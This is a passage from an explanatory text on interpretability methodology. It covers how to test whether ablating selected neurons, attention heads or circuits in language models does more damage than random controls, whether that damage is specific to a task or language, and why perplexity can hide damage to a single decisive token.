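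*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the activations of selected language neurons with their means on other languages and measured each shift in units of the neuron's standard deviation. It then shifted random neurons in the same layers by as many of their own standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the random neurons did about 1 percent as much damage. This is good evidence that shifting neurons unusually far from their means isn't enough to cause the harm. But if the selected neurons vary more than the random ones, or have larger output vectors, shifting them by the same number of standard deviations changes the residual stream more.

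### Which neurons may enter the draw

The result also depends on which neurons the random set is drawn from. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) looks for neurons that lead a model to say it is being tested. It ranks all neurons by how selectively they respond, takes the top ones as its target set, and removes the top 50,000 from the pool before drawing a control from the same layers. This keeps other highly ranked neurons out of the control, but also makes it easier for the target set to do more damage than the control. In a model the size of Qwen3-8B, it would exclude 11 percent of all neurons, including many that might have done comparable damage.

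In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared circuits, made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, with random circuits drawn either from outside the tested circuit or from the whole model. They call a circuit partially necessary if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size at least 90 percent of the time. All four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers passed when the random circuits came only from outside the tested circuit. When they came from the whole model, one of the four, a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, failed. Random circuits drawn from the whole model can include some of the tested circuit's own connections, which makes the test harder to pass. If the target set is a few dozen neurons among hundreds of thousands,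 such overlap would be rare, so excluding only the target set from the random draws changes little.

### Why selected neurons nearly always win

Researchers usually choose the target neurons for their strong response or large estimated effect, so even before the test, we should expect ablating them to do more damage than ablating an ordinary random set.

Suppose that the effects of removing each of 1,000 neurons on a log-probability follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. Removing one of the 12 most harmful to remove would lower the log-probability by about 0.026 nats on average. If effects add up, removing all 12 would lower it by 0.31 nats, while removing a random 12 would typically change it by no more than about 0.035 nats. The selected set would do much more damage than the random one, even if its neurons had nothing in common except their large individual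 effects.

If the bell curve comes from measurement noise on a few prompts, the selected neurons' advantage disappears on held-out prompts, which played no part in the selection. The advantage remains if some neurons consistently matter more than others, so testing on held-out prompts doesn't rule out having selected neurons that are influential for an uninteresting reason, such as large activations.

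Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, studied 16 Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained on code. For each construct, Wilam zeroed the 5 percent of neurons that responded to it most, and measured the loss where the grammar fixes the next token. To compare neurons, Wilam divided each response by the neuron's usual variation. When Wilam calculated this variation separately for 20 kinds of position in the code, zeroing the selected neurons typically raised the loss by 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size. When Wilam used one variation figure per neuron for all positions, the excess was 0.73 nats. But the second method isn't better at finding neurons for the construct. It also picks neurons whose responses are large only because of the position in the code, and Wilam notes that zeroing larger responses tends to raise the loss more.

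In the capital-city experiment, Yavuz tried to control for activation size by including neurons with high activations but a low estimated effect. But ablating neurons chosen for their low estimated effect is likely to do little harm, so they are a weak comparison for neurons chosen partly for a high estimated effect.

A search over many units can also find false patterns. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) finds similar false patterns in a language model with random weights and argues that researchers should test every finding against an explicit alternative. It names Shi and colleagues' tests as the closest existing example.

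### Did the code remove the right thing?

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) works through most of these checks in GPT-2 Small. The study ablates attention heads, which stand in for neurons here. Heads are units that work in parallel inside an attention block. GPT-2 Small has 12 in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all, few enough that Huang could measure the effect of every one.

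The audit began with an error in existing code. An attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one list, then multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, which mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the result after this mixing. Suppose a simplified block has two heads that output 4 and 1, and the projection turns them into their sum and difference, (5, 3). Zeroing the first head's output before the projection correctly removes that head and leaves (1, −1). Zeroing the first coordinate after the projection leaves (0, 3), which removes part of both heads' contributions and keeps the rest.

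Huang measured the effect of each of the 144 heads with both methods. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and no head was among the five most important by both methods. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001, and the two top fives again had no heads in common.

The same mistake is possible with neurons: the code might zero a coordinate of the MLP block's output instead of one in its hidden layer. The code still runs and the model's answers change, so a researcher who checks only for a change will miss the error.

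Huang's tests check that the code zeroes exactly the requested slice before the projection, leaves the other values there unchanged, and restores the original output when switched off. The study of evaluation awareness also tests how it numbers neurons and how many it selected. It checks that the intact and ablated models produce different outputs, which guards against an intervention that never takes effect.

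### From random draws to a p-value

With the corrected code, Huang chose heads for a simple copying task. Each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, and the model should continue with the fourth. Huang made 200 prompts and split them evenly into discovery and held-out sets before measuring any head's effect. The target set was the five heads whose ablation most lowered the log-probability of the correct word on the discovery prompts. Three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last.

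On the held-out prompts, ablating one of these heads at a time lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, a loss of about a third of its probability. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and averaged their single-head effects in the same way. The mean over these sets was 0.029 nats, and 90 percent of them fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Another 1,000 sets, which matched the selected set layer by layer but excluded its heads, had a mean of 0.051. None of the sets did as much damage as the selected heads.

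The p-value expresses how surprising this would be if the selected set were just another random draw. Say there are B random sets, and k of them do at least as much damage as the selected set. With the selected set included, there are B + 1 sets, and the selected one ranks in place k + 1. If it were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any place, so the probability of ranking at least that high is

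p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

For k = 0 and B = 1,000, p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The simpler estimate k/B, the share of random sets that did as much damage, would give a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this is dangerous when researchers run many tests. With 1,000 random rearrangements of the data for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

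The number of draws limits how small p can be. With one random set (B = 1), the lowest possible p-value is 1/2. Even if the neurons in the Lion King demonstration had no special role, they would do more damage than one random set about half the time. The large gap between 0.24 and 0.91 makes chance less plausible, but we can't tell from one draw how much random sets differ. It takes at least 19 draws to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

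Testing one random group of neurons per question, across many questions, can support a claim about the selection method. In Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each two-step question and replaced their activations with those from the question's first step. The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions. It never did when the replacement was made in one random group per question instead. This is good evidence that the method tends to find influential neurons, but much weaker evidence about the neurons selected for any particular question.

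Random sets can differ greatly in the damage they do, because a few happen to include a neuron that much of the model depends on. Wilam found that the spread of this damage kept growing as more sets were drawn, so it wasn't a stable unit for measuring how far the selected set was from the average. Ranking the sets by damage avoids this problem. For 8 of the 16 Python constructs, ablating the selected neurons at the end of training did more damage than ablating any of 320 random sets. Each of these 8 results had a p-value of 1/321, which stays just below 0.05 when multiplied by 16 to correct for the 16 tests. With 200 random sets, the corrected value would have been above 0.05.

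The calculation assumes that the researcher didn't use the test prompts to choose the set. On Huang's discovery prompts, the top five heads have the largest average effect of any five because they were chosen that way, so p would be about 0.001 even if every difference between heads were noise. Using held-out prompts makes the test meaningful, but it is still fairly easy for the top five to have a larger effect than random heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. When some heads are so consistently more important than others, ablating the top five will almost certainly do more damage than ablating random sets, whatever function those five heads serve.

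### When accuracy can't show the damage

Huang used log-probability because accuracy would have hidden much of the damage. GPT-2 Small gave the right word in 99.5 percent of the copying prompts. An answer counts as right if the correct token is the most probable one, regardless of its lead. If an ablation lowers the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other token rises above 0.3, accuracy stays the same, while the log-probability falls by 0.59 nats. Because of this ceiling effect, a moderate loss may not show up in accuracy, though a large enough one would.

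Such losses could easily stay hidden in the copying task. The mean log-probability of the right word was −0.83, or a typical probability of 0.44. Subtracting the selected heads' average effect of 0.412 nats from that mean gives a probability of 0.29, which can still be the highest among tens of thousands of tokens.

Huang also tested the model on 200 sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, and it got none right. Since accuracy was already zero, no ablation could lower it (a floor effect), and a researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the ablation had spared addition. But the log-probability of the right sum, which was −7.44 (a probability of about 1 in 1,700), could still fall.

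Ceiling and floor effects can both hide damage. When scores are near the ceiling, a target set or a random set can do considerable damage and still look harmless. Yavuz's count of changed answers has the same problem, because a random group could remove much of the margin without making the model prefer the intermediate answer. When scores on a control task are near the floor, further damage to that task doesn't show, so a general impairment can look like a specific one.

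Huang used the addition task to test whether the five heads mattered specifically for copying. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by 0.273 nats on average, about two-thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects was 0.139 nats, compared with a mean of 0.011 for random sets of heads. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least that large, giving a p-value of 0.078.

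In DistilGPT2, the same procedure found heads whose effect was clearly larger on copying (p = 0.001). For GPT-2 Small, Huang committed to doing one larger run, with 500 prompts per task, and reporting it whatever the outcome. The selected heads again did more damage to copying than random heads did (p = 0.001), but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and its p-value rose to 0.274. Huang concluded that the effect on copying was repeatable and larger than the controls could explain, but found no reliable evidence that it was specific to copying.

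## Is the damage confined to the behaviour being studied?

Huang's selected heads did more damage than random heads, but there was no reliable evidence that they were specific to copying. A comparison with random neurons keeps the prompts the same and changes which neurons are ablated. To test whether the damage is specific, a researcher has to ablate the same neurons and change the prompts. Some target sets do more damage than random neurons, but the damage isn't specific to the behaviour being studied. The keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues studied are an extreme case, because removing them brought every score to zero. It would be misleading to call them mathematics neurons, because the model needs them just as much for the other tasks.

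The two comparisons work best together, because any ablation disrupts some prompts more than others. Suppose ablating a target set lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 1.2 nats on target prompts and 0.5 nats on control prompts, while ablating random sets lowers it by 0.3 and 0.1 nats. The target set then does 0.9 nats more damage than random sets on target prompts and 0.4 nats more on control prompts. Only the 0.5-nat difference between these figures is evidence of selective damage.

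### Four kinds of control prompt

The choice of control prompts depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher believes that the 18 Lion King neurons in Qwen3-32B perform the step from Simba to his father's killer. Each control below tests a different alternative explanation.

| Kind of control | Example | What damage to it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same format, another task | A two-step riddle about geography | The neurons help with riddles on any subject |
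| Same topic, another demand | "Which studio made *The Lion King*?" | The neurons help the model recall anything about the film |
| Near-identical pair | The same riddle, reworded to ask for the hero | The neurons serve a step that both versions share, such as recognising the Pride Lands |
| Ordinary text | Encyclopaedia articles | Losing the neurons harms the model in general |

Ordinary text is the easiest control to find and the weakest. Few sentences in an encyclopaedia require a two-step inference about a film, so an ablation could destroy many narrow skills and hardly change the model's average performance on such text. If the model can still answer the reworded riddle after the ablation, that is much stronger evidence that the damage is confined, because the two prompts differ in little besides the step being studied.

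The control prompts should also be about as easy to damage as the target prompts, since ceiling and floor effects can hide damage to the controls. One remedy is to choose control prompts on which the intact model has about the same margin as on the target prompts.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with brain injuries. Patients with damage to Broca's area speak haltingly but often understand much of what they hear. That alone doesn't show that the region is specific to speaking, because speaking may simply be more fragile, so that any injury would harm it first. In 1874 the physician Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back in the brain who spoke fluently, though often without making sense, and understood poorly. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of findings a double dissociation. If speaking were just more fragile than understanding, no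 injury should harm understanding and leave speech fluent.

The same reasoning applies to neurons. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, looked for neurons that process particular languages in BLOOM-7b1, a multilingual model. They gave the model the same 100 Bible verses in nine languages and selected, for each language, the neurons that contributed unusually strongly to the similarity between its activations on different verses in that language. Then they switched off one language's neurons at a time and measured the model's perplexity on BBC articles. For English and Chinese, perplexity rose by these percentages:

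| | English neurons off | Chinese neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 22% | 6% |
| Chinese text | 3% | 47% |

This is a double dissociation. Switching off the English neurons hurt English more than Chinese, so Chinese isn't merely the more fragile language. The number of neurons can't explain the pattern either. The Chinese set is about twice as large (31,185 neurons against 15,935), yet switching it off did less damage to English than switching off the English set.

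A table like this allows two comparisons. Each column compares two kinds of text under the same ablation, while each row compares two ablations on the same kind of text. Here both support the claim that the neurons are specific to their languages, but they can disagree, as they do for English and Arabic:

| | English neurons off | Arabic neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 22% | 55% |
| Arabic text | 4% | 309% |

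Each set did the most damage to its own language, as the columns show. But the rows for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese show that losing the Arabic neurons hurt those languages more than losing their own did. The size of the Arabic set, 46,313 neurons, doesn't explain this. Switching off 49,152 random neurons raised perplexity by only 10 to 13 percent in every language, while switching off the Arabic set raised it by 47 to 109 percent in the eight other languages. Zeng and colleagues conclude that switching off one language's neurons leaves the others almost unaffected, which fairly describes most of their results but not those for Arabic.

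### Equal damage on one scale, unequal on another

Whether an ablation does more damage on one kind of prompt than another can depend on the scale used to measure the damage. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.45 on a target prompt and from 0.10 to 0.05 on a control prompt. The absolute drop is nine times larger on the target prompt, but both probabilities fall by half.

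| Measure of the loss | Target: 0.90 to 0.45 | Control: 0.10 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 45 | 5 |
| Log-probability, in nats | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Log-odds | 2.40 | 0.75 |

The damage looks highly selective when measured in percentage points. But both probabilities have halved, so both log-probabilities have fallen by the same amount, and on that scale the damage isn't selective. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), give a third result. They equal the margin between two candidate answers when those two share all the probability.

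The choice of scale can even change which prompt appears more affected. If an ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 2.4 on both prompts, the answer's probability again falls from 0.90 to 0.45 on the target prompt, and it falls from 0.10 to 0.01 on the control prompt. The target prompt loses more in percentage points (45 against 9), but the control prompt loses more in log-probability (2.3 nats against 0.7).

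Row comparisons largely avoid this problem. On any single prompt, the ablation that leaves the right answer with the lower probability also leaves it with the lower log-probability and log-odds, so the set of neurons whose removal did more harm is the same on all three scales. It can still differ between scales when results are averaged over many prompts. Column comparisons do not avoid the problem, so a study that relies on them should report its results on more than one scale, or use target and control prompts on which the intact model gives the right answer about the same probability.

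### Neurons for particular languages

Language neurons are among the most thoroughly tested examples of selective damage, partly because every language can serve as a control for the others. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the selection method that many later studies use. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of several languages. For each neuron and each language k, they recorded pₖ, the share of tokens on which the output of the neuron's gate was above zero. They divided each pₖ by the sum over all languages, so that the results p′ₖ add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

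H = −Σ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ

A neuron's entropy is low when its activity is concentrated in one or two languages. With four languages, a neuron that is active on half of the tokens in each has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. A neuron that is active on 54 percent of French tokens and 2 percent of the tokens in each other language has an entropy of 0.43. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, but also required each to be active on a large share of tokens in at least one language (51.5 percent in LLaMA-2 70B). Otherwise the method would select neurons that respond only to a handful of French tokens.

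Tang and colleagues set the neurons they had selected for each language to zero and measured perplexity in all the languages. In LLaMA-2 7B, the large increases occurred mainly when the neurons and the text belonged to the same language. The main exceptions involved related languages. Zeroing the Chinese neurons also raised perplexity on Japanese text, and vice versa, and about a quarter of the neurons selected for these two languages were the same. When they gradually enlarged the French set in LLaMA-2 70B, perplexity rose sharply in French, clearly in Spanish, and only a little in the other languages.

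They also asked the 70B model open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate its answers from 1 to 10. These are the average ratings for three of the six languages:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

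Ablating random neurons made little difference, so the selected neurons matter. But ablating the French or Spanish set did almost as much damage to the other language as to its own. Without the Spanish neurons, the rating for French fell by 1.62 points and the rating for Spanish by 1.50, so the "Spanish" neurons seem slightly more important for French. As a share of the original rating, however, Spanish lost more (43 percent against 39 percent). Each column of this table covers one language, so comparing ratings within a column avoids this problem of scale. By that comparison, both languages did worst without their own neurons, but only by a small margin.

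One answer shows how narrow the damage can be. When asked in simplified Chinese to imagine standing on the summit of Everest, the model without its simplified-Chinese neurons still described a climber's excitement, but in traditional characters mixed with English phrases. A low rating for such an answer mainly reflects the loss of a writing system, not of the ability to answer the question.

Tang and colleagues selected neurons by their responses, which doesn't guarantee that removing them does harm. Morcos and colleagues found that the most selective units in image networks weren't the most important ones. This was also true in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and when they replaced their selectivity index with mutual information, which can be high for units that carry some information about many classes. In the network trained on CIFAR-10, removing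 more selective units tended to do less harm, but this tendency came mostly from the early layers. In the later layers, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

The results on language neurons are compatible with this because the two studies measured different kinds of damage. Morcos and colleagues measured how much removing each unit changed the loss over all classes together. If a unit matters only for recognising sevens, removing it can affect only about a tenth of digit images, so the overall loss changes little even if the network can no longer recognise a seven. Tang and colleagues measured the damage in each language separately, and they removed thousands of neurons at once. Their results show that a group of selective neurons can be important for the inputs it responds to, but the results of Morcos and colleagues are a reason not to assume that a selective unit is important for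 the network as a whole.

### Neurons that several languages share

Later studies found many neurons that don't fit the division into specific and general ones. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, counted the languages in which each neuron is often active. They called neurons with exactly one such language "language-specific" and those with several, but not all, "language-related". They tested a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions in ten languages. Switching off both a language's specific and related neurons harmed performance in that language more than switching off the specific ones alone. Performance in the other languages fell little, apparently because each shares only a few of those neurons.

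The accuracy measure makes it harder to tell what the model lost. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the model wrote in the right language. A model that solved the problem but explained the solution in English would score the same as one that could no longer do the arithmetic. Counting correct numbers in any language would have separated the two cases.

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, provide a clear example of neurons that are necessary for a language without being specific to it. They looked for neurons in the first 20 layers of LLaMA3-8B that move the model's representation of a sentence towards a region where different languages overlap. For each of four languages they zeroed the 1,000 neurons that did this most strongly, about 0.2 percent of the total, and asked factual questions in that language. They scored the answers with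 F1, which measures the overlap in words with the correct answer and runs from 0 to 1. On questions that the intact model had answered reasonably well, the average score fell by this much:

| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Loss without the selected neurons | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Loss without random neurons from the same layers | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

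In every language, ablating the selected neurons did far more damage than ablating random ones, but the sets for different languages overlap heavily. The Dutch and Italian sets share about 857 of their 1,000 neurons (75 percent of all the neurons in either set). Ablating the "Italian" neurons would therefore almost certainly harm the model's Dutch as well. Someone who saw only the Italian results and the random control might easily conclude that these neurons were specific to Italian.

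Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, also selected neurons by entropy, but raised their activations instead of zeroing them. On a test of common-sense reasoning, this changed average accuracy in the language the neurons were selected for by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In other languages, accuracy fell by 3.4 to 7.2 points. This is probably because French text, for example, already activates the French neurons, so raising them further changes little, whereas on Japanese text it adds a signal that doesn't belong there. The selectivity of an intervention can therefore depend on whether it amplifies neurons or removes them, so an experiment that does one can't show how selective the other would be.

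### Programming languages

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the entropy method to English and 11 programming languages. The original method selects very different numbers of neurons for different languages, such as 836 for English and more than 6,000 for French in LLaMA-2 70B. Kargaran and colleagues selected the same number for every language, so that a language couldn't appear more affected just because its set of neurons was larger.

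When Kargaran and colleagues switched off about 400 neurons per language, the damage was mostly limited to that language. With larger sets, the results for two models diverged. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose more in the target language than in the others, and this gap widened for most languages but stayed small for C# and Java. These two languages resemble several others in the study, and their representations in the model's middle layers were the most similar to those of other programming languages. In CodeLlama 7B, which was trained further on large amounts of code, only switching off the English neurons did clearly more damage to the target language than to the others. Switching off more than 12,500 neurons for one programming language sometimes damaged the others more than the target.

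They suggest that CodeLlama shares most of its neurons for code between programming languages because of its extra training. Consistent with this, the neurons that the method selected for only one programming language lay mainly in the last three layers, where the model prepares its output, and CodeLlama had fewer of them than Llama 3.1.

The results for English also show that whether a set of neurons counts as specific to English depends on the choice of controls. Kargaran and colleagues point out that in models trained mainly on English, it is hard to find English neurons whose removal leaves other human languages unharmed. Yet they could remove English neurons with little effect on programming languages.

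### Circuits for six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested whether circuits, the sets of units behind a behaviour, are specific to tasks rather than languages. They used five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, completing sentences with the right name, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, answering easy science questions, and answering hard ones. They defined circuits at two levels of detail. The coarse units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which number between 234 and 1,188 per model, and the fine units were individual neurons, which number between 229,376 and 350,208.

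One study estimated how much each unit contributed to the right answer on each of 1,000 examples of a task. The top 10 percent of units for an example formed that example's circuit, and the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task circuit. The study did this with two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP, then zeroed the units in the task circuits and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

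Their measure of necessity compares the circuit with random units from outside it that match it in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random units − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

To measure whether the damage was specific, they ablated the circuits of the other tasks as well. Let Δ(A, B) be the accuracy that the model loses on task A when it loses the circuit for task B. Then

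specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks

Suppose the intact model scores 90 percent on addition, 80 percent with the random units ablated and 35 percent with the addition circuit ablated. The necessity is then 0.5. Ablating the addition circuit lowers the score by 55 points. If ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 25 points on average, the specificity gap is 30 points. Both measures are based on different ablations tested on the same task, so neither requires comparing a loss on addition with a loss on science questions.

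| Averages over models and tasks | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The first row shows a set that is necessary for a task but not specific to it. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy far more than ablating random heads and blocks, but ablating the circuit for a different task reduced it just as much. The gap of 5.4 points for RelP came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, and in the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

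The coarse circuits weren't specific because they shared most of their parts. The six circuits that EAP-IG found in Llama-3.2-3B had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons that may serve many different purposes, so removing the whole block is likely to affect most tasks. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. This usually damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. The only exception was addition, where it removed 95 percent of the accuracy on sums and 25 percent on the other tasks.

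The neuron circuits were much more specific and barely overlapped, except for those of the easy and hard science questions. In all five models, removing a task's own circuit did more damage on average than removing another task's. The difference was somewhat larger when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their means, so it isn't a by-product of zeroing. Even so, the damage wasn't confined to the target task. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and reduced accuracy on each of the three multiple-choice tasks by 55 to 72 percent. Removing another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 percent.

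The neuron circuits had a different weakness, which is that few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. To measure this, Li and Subramani calculated the share of each example's circuit that also belonged to the circuit for the task:

reuse = average of (number of units in both the task circuit and the example's circuit / number of units in the example's circuit)

With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6 percent for heads and blocks but 3.9 percent for neurons. With RelP, it was 78.4 percent for heads and blocks and 4.5 percent for neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for a single example contains about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit contains 2,242. Ablating the task circuit can therefore do a lot of damage and still miss most of the neurons that contribute to any particular answer.

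This may be why the name-completion task was an exception. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred across the sentences left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each sentence's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between sentences.

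The six tasks differ in format as well as in the skills they require. For example, every addition prompt begins with "Compute:" and every logic prompt with "Evaluate:". Neurons that recur across all the examples of a task could be responding to its format, and removing them would still produce a specificity gap. Controls with the same format but a different task, such as subtraction prompts that also begin with "Compute:", could test this.

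The circuits also depended heavily on the estimation method. For the same task, the two methods' neuron circuits overlapped by only 0.16, on a scale from 0 (no shared neurons) to 1 (identical circuits). Their coarse circuits overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. A set of neurons can therefore be necessary and fairly specific even if another reasonable method would find a different set.

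### Two cells on one Sudoku board

The closest possible control comes from within the same input. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) used one in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, a study of a small transformer they trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. Apart from a few special tokens, such as one that marks the end of the clues, each token in its vocabulary places one digit in one cell of the grid. The model solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles completely.

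They looked for neurons in the last MLP block that become active when only one digit can still go in a particular cell. For each neuron and cell, they took the neuron's average activation when the cell had one possible digit and subtracted its highest average for any other number of possible digits. Most differences were close to zero, but 91 neurons had differences above 3. These covered the whole board, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

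Kniazev and Fijalkow then collected 1,000 positions from puzzles they hadn't used before, each with two cells that had only one possible digit left. The model could correctly fill either cell next, and it divided most of its probability between them. They took the cell it was about to fill and replaced the activation of that cell's neuron or neurons with the average. The logit of the right digit fell by 11.4 for that cell and rose by 0.66 for the other.

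Both measurements come from the same board and the same run of the model, so the two placements can't differ in prompt length, wording or the number of neurons removed. Using logits also mattered, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. The probability of the first placement fell by 0.59, so other placements had to gain what it lost. Measured by probability, the ablation would have appeared to help the second placement even if the model treated that placement no differently.

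The same study includes a similar test of three attention heads, each of which keeps the model from repeating digits in one part of the board. Ablating a head raised the logits of illegal digits by 0.94 to 1.69 in that head's part of the board and lowered them by 0.11 to 0.22 in a comparable part.

The damage from ablating the neurons was confined to one cell, but it probably extended to all nine digits in that cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow found from the output weights that each neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount, so comparing the right digit with the other eight would probably have shown equal damage to all of them. Before the last MLP block, the right digit already ranked first among the nine in 98.77 percent of cases. The neurons seem to make the model fill that cell next, while earlier layers determine which digit goes in it.

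## What does a rise in perplexity show, and what does it miss?

Many ablation studies, including several of the language-neuron studies, measure damage by the rise in perplexity. As Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, the measure is popular partly because it needs no labelled answers. The next token in any text serves as the right answer. Perplexity also changes continuously, so it can reveal damage too small to change any of the model's answers.

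Let pₜ be the probability that the intact model gives to token t of a text, and qₜ the probability that the ablated model gives to it. The logarithm of each model's perplexity is its average negative log-probability per token. Subtracting the intact model's average from the ablated model's gives

ln(ablated perplexity / intact perplexity) = (1/N) × Σ (ln pₜ − ln qₜ)

The right-hand side is the average drop in log-probability per token. If perplexity doubles, the average drop is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether perplexity went from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. The ratio of two perplexities is therefore more informative than their difference. But the ratio depends only on the average, so very different patterns of damage can produce the same ratio.

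### One decisive token in 200

Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains one that depends on the behaviour being studied, such as the answer to a riddle. An ablation lowers the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.01 and leaves the other 199 alone. The decisive token loses ln 90, or 4.5 nats, which is 0.0225 nats per token when averaged over the text. A perplexity of 10.0 becomes 10.2. An ablation that slightly harms every prediction can have the same result:

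| | Loss on the decisive token | Loss on each other token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model loses the answer | 4.5 nats | 0 | 10.0 to 10.2 |
| The model gets slightly worse at everything | 0.0225 nats | 0.0225 nats | 10.0 to 10.2 |

In the second case, the probability of the decisive token falls only from 0.9 to 0.88. In a text of 2,000 tokens, losing the answer would raise perplexity from 10.0 to 10.02. Ablating the 18 Lion King neurons lowered the log-probability of "Scar" by about 1.3 nats more than ablating random neurons did. A loss of that size on one token in 200 would raise perplexity from 10.0 to 10.07.

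A large rise is easier to interpret. A single token could double the perplexity of a 200-token text only if its log-probability fell by 139 nats, which would divide its probability by about 10⁶⁰. A doubling therefore almost always means that the ablation harmed the predictions of many tokens.

Common words make the dilution worse. According to *Paloma* (2023), which introduces a collection of texts for testing language models, 5 percent of vocabulary entries account for roughly half of the loss. Models predict common words better than rare ones on average, but common words occur so often that their losses still dominate the total, and a name like "Scar" contributes almost nothing.

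Veličković, Barbero and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a broad class of transformers in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026). If a model can copy some endless string of bits with near certainty, however much of it appears in the prompt, then there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with a perplexity close to 1, the best possible value. They tested a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, both a small transformer and Gemma 3 4B became less likely to copy the final 1, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together.

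An ablation's effect on perplexity is diluted little when most tokens in the text depend on the behaviour. Perplexity therefore works fairly well for language neurons, since predicting almost any word of a French article requires French. It works much worse for arithmetic or two-step questions, where the behaviour may determine a single token.

### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues report some of the largest mismatches between perplexity and ability. They looked for neurons that a model needs for every kind of task, using only four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a request for a Python function and a word problem in Chinese. For each neuron (which they define as a row or column of any weight matrix), they averaged the absolute activation over the tokens of the model's response. Within each matrix, they kept the neurons that were among the most active for all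 four prompts. They then zeroed a growing share of these neurons until they found a very small set whose removal made the model collapse.

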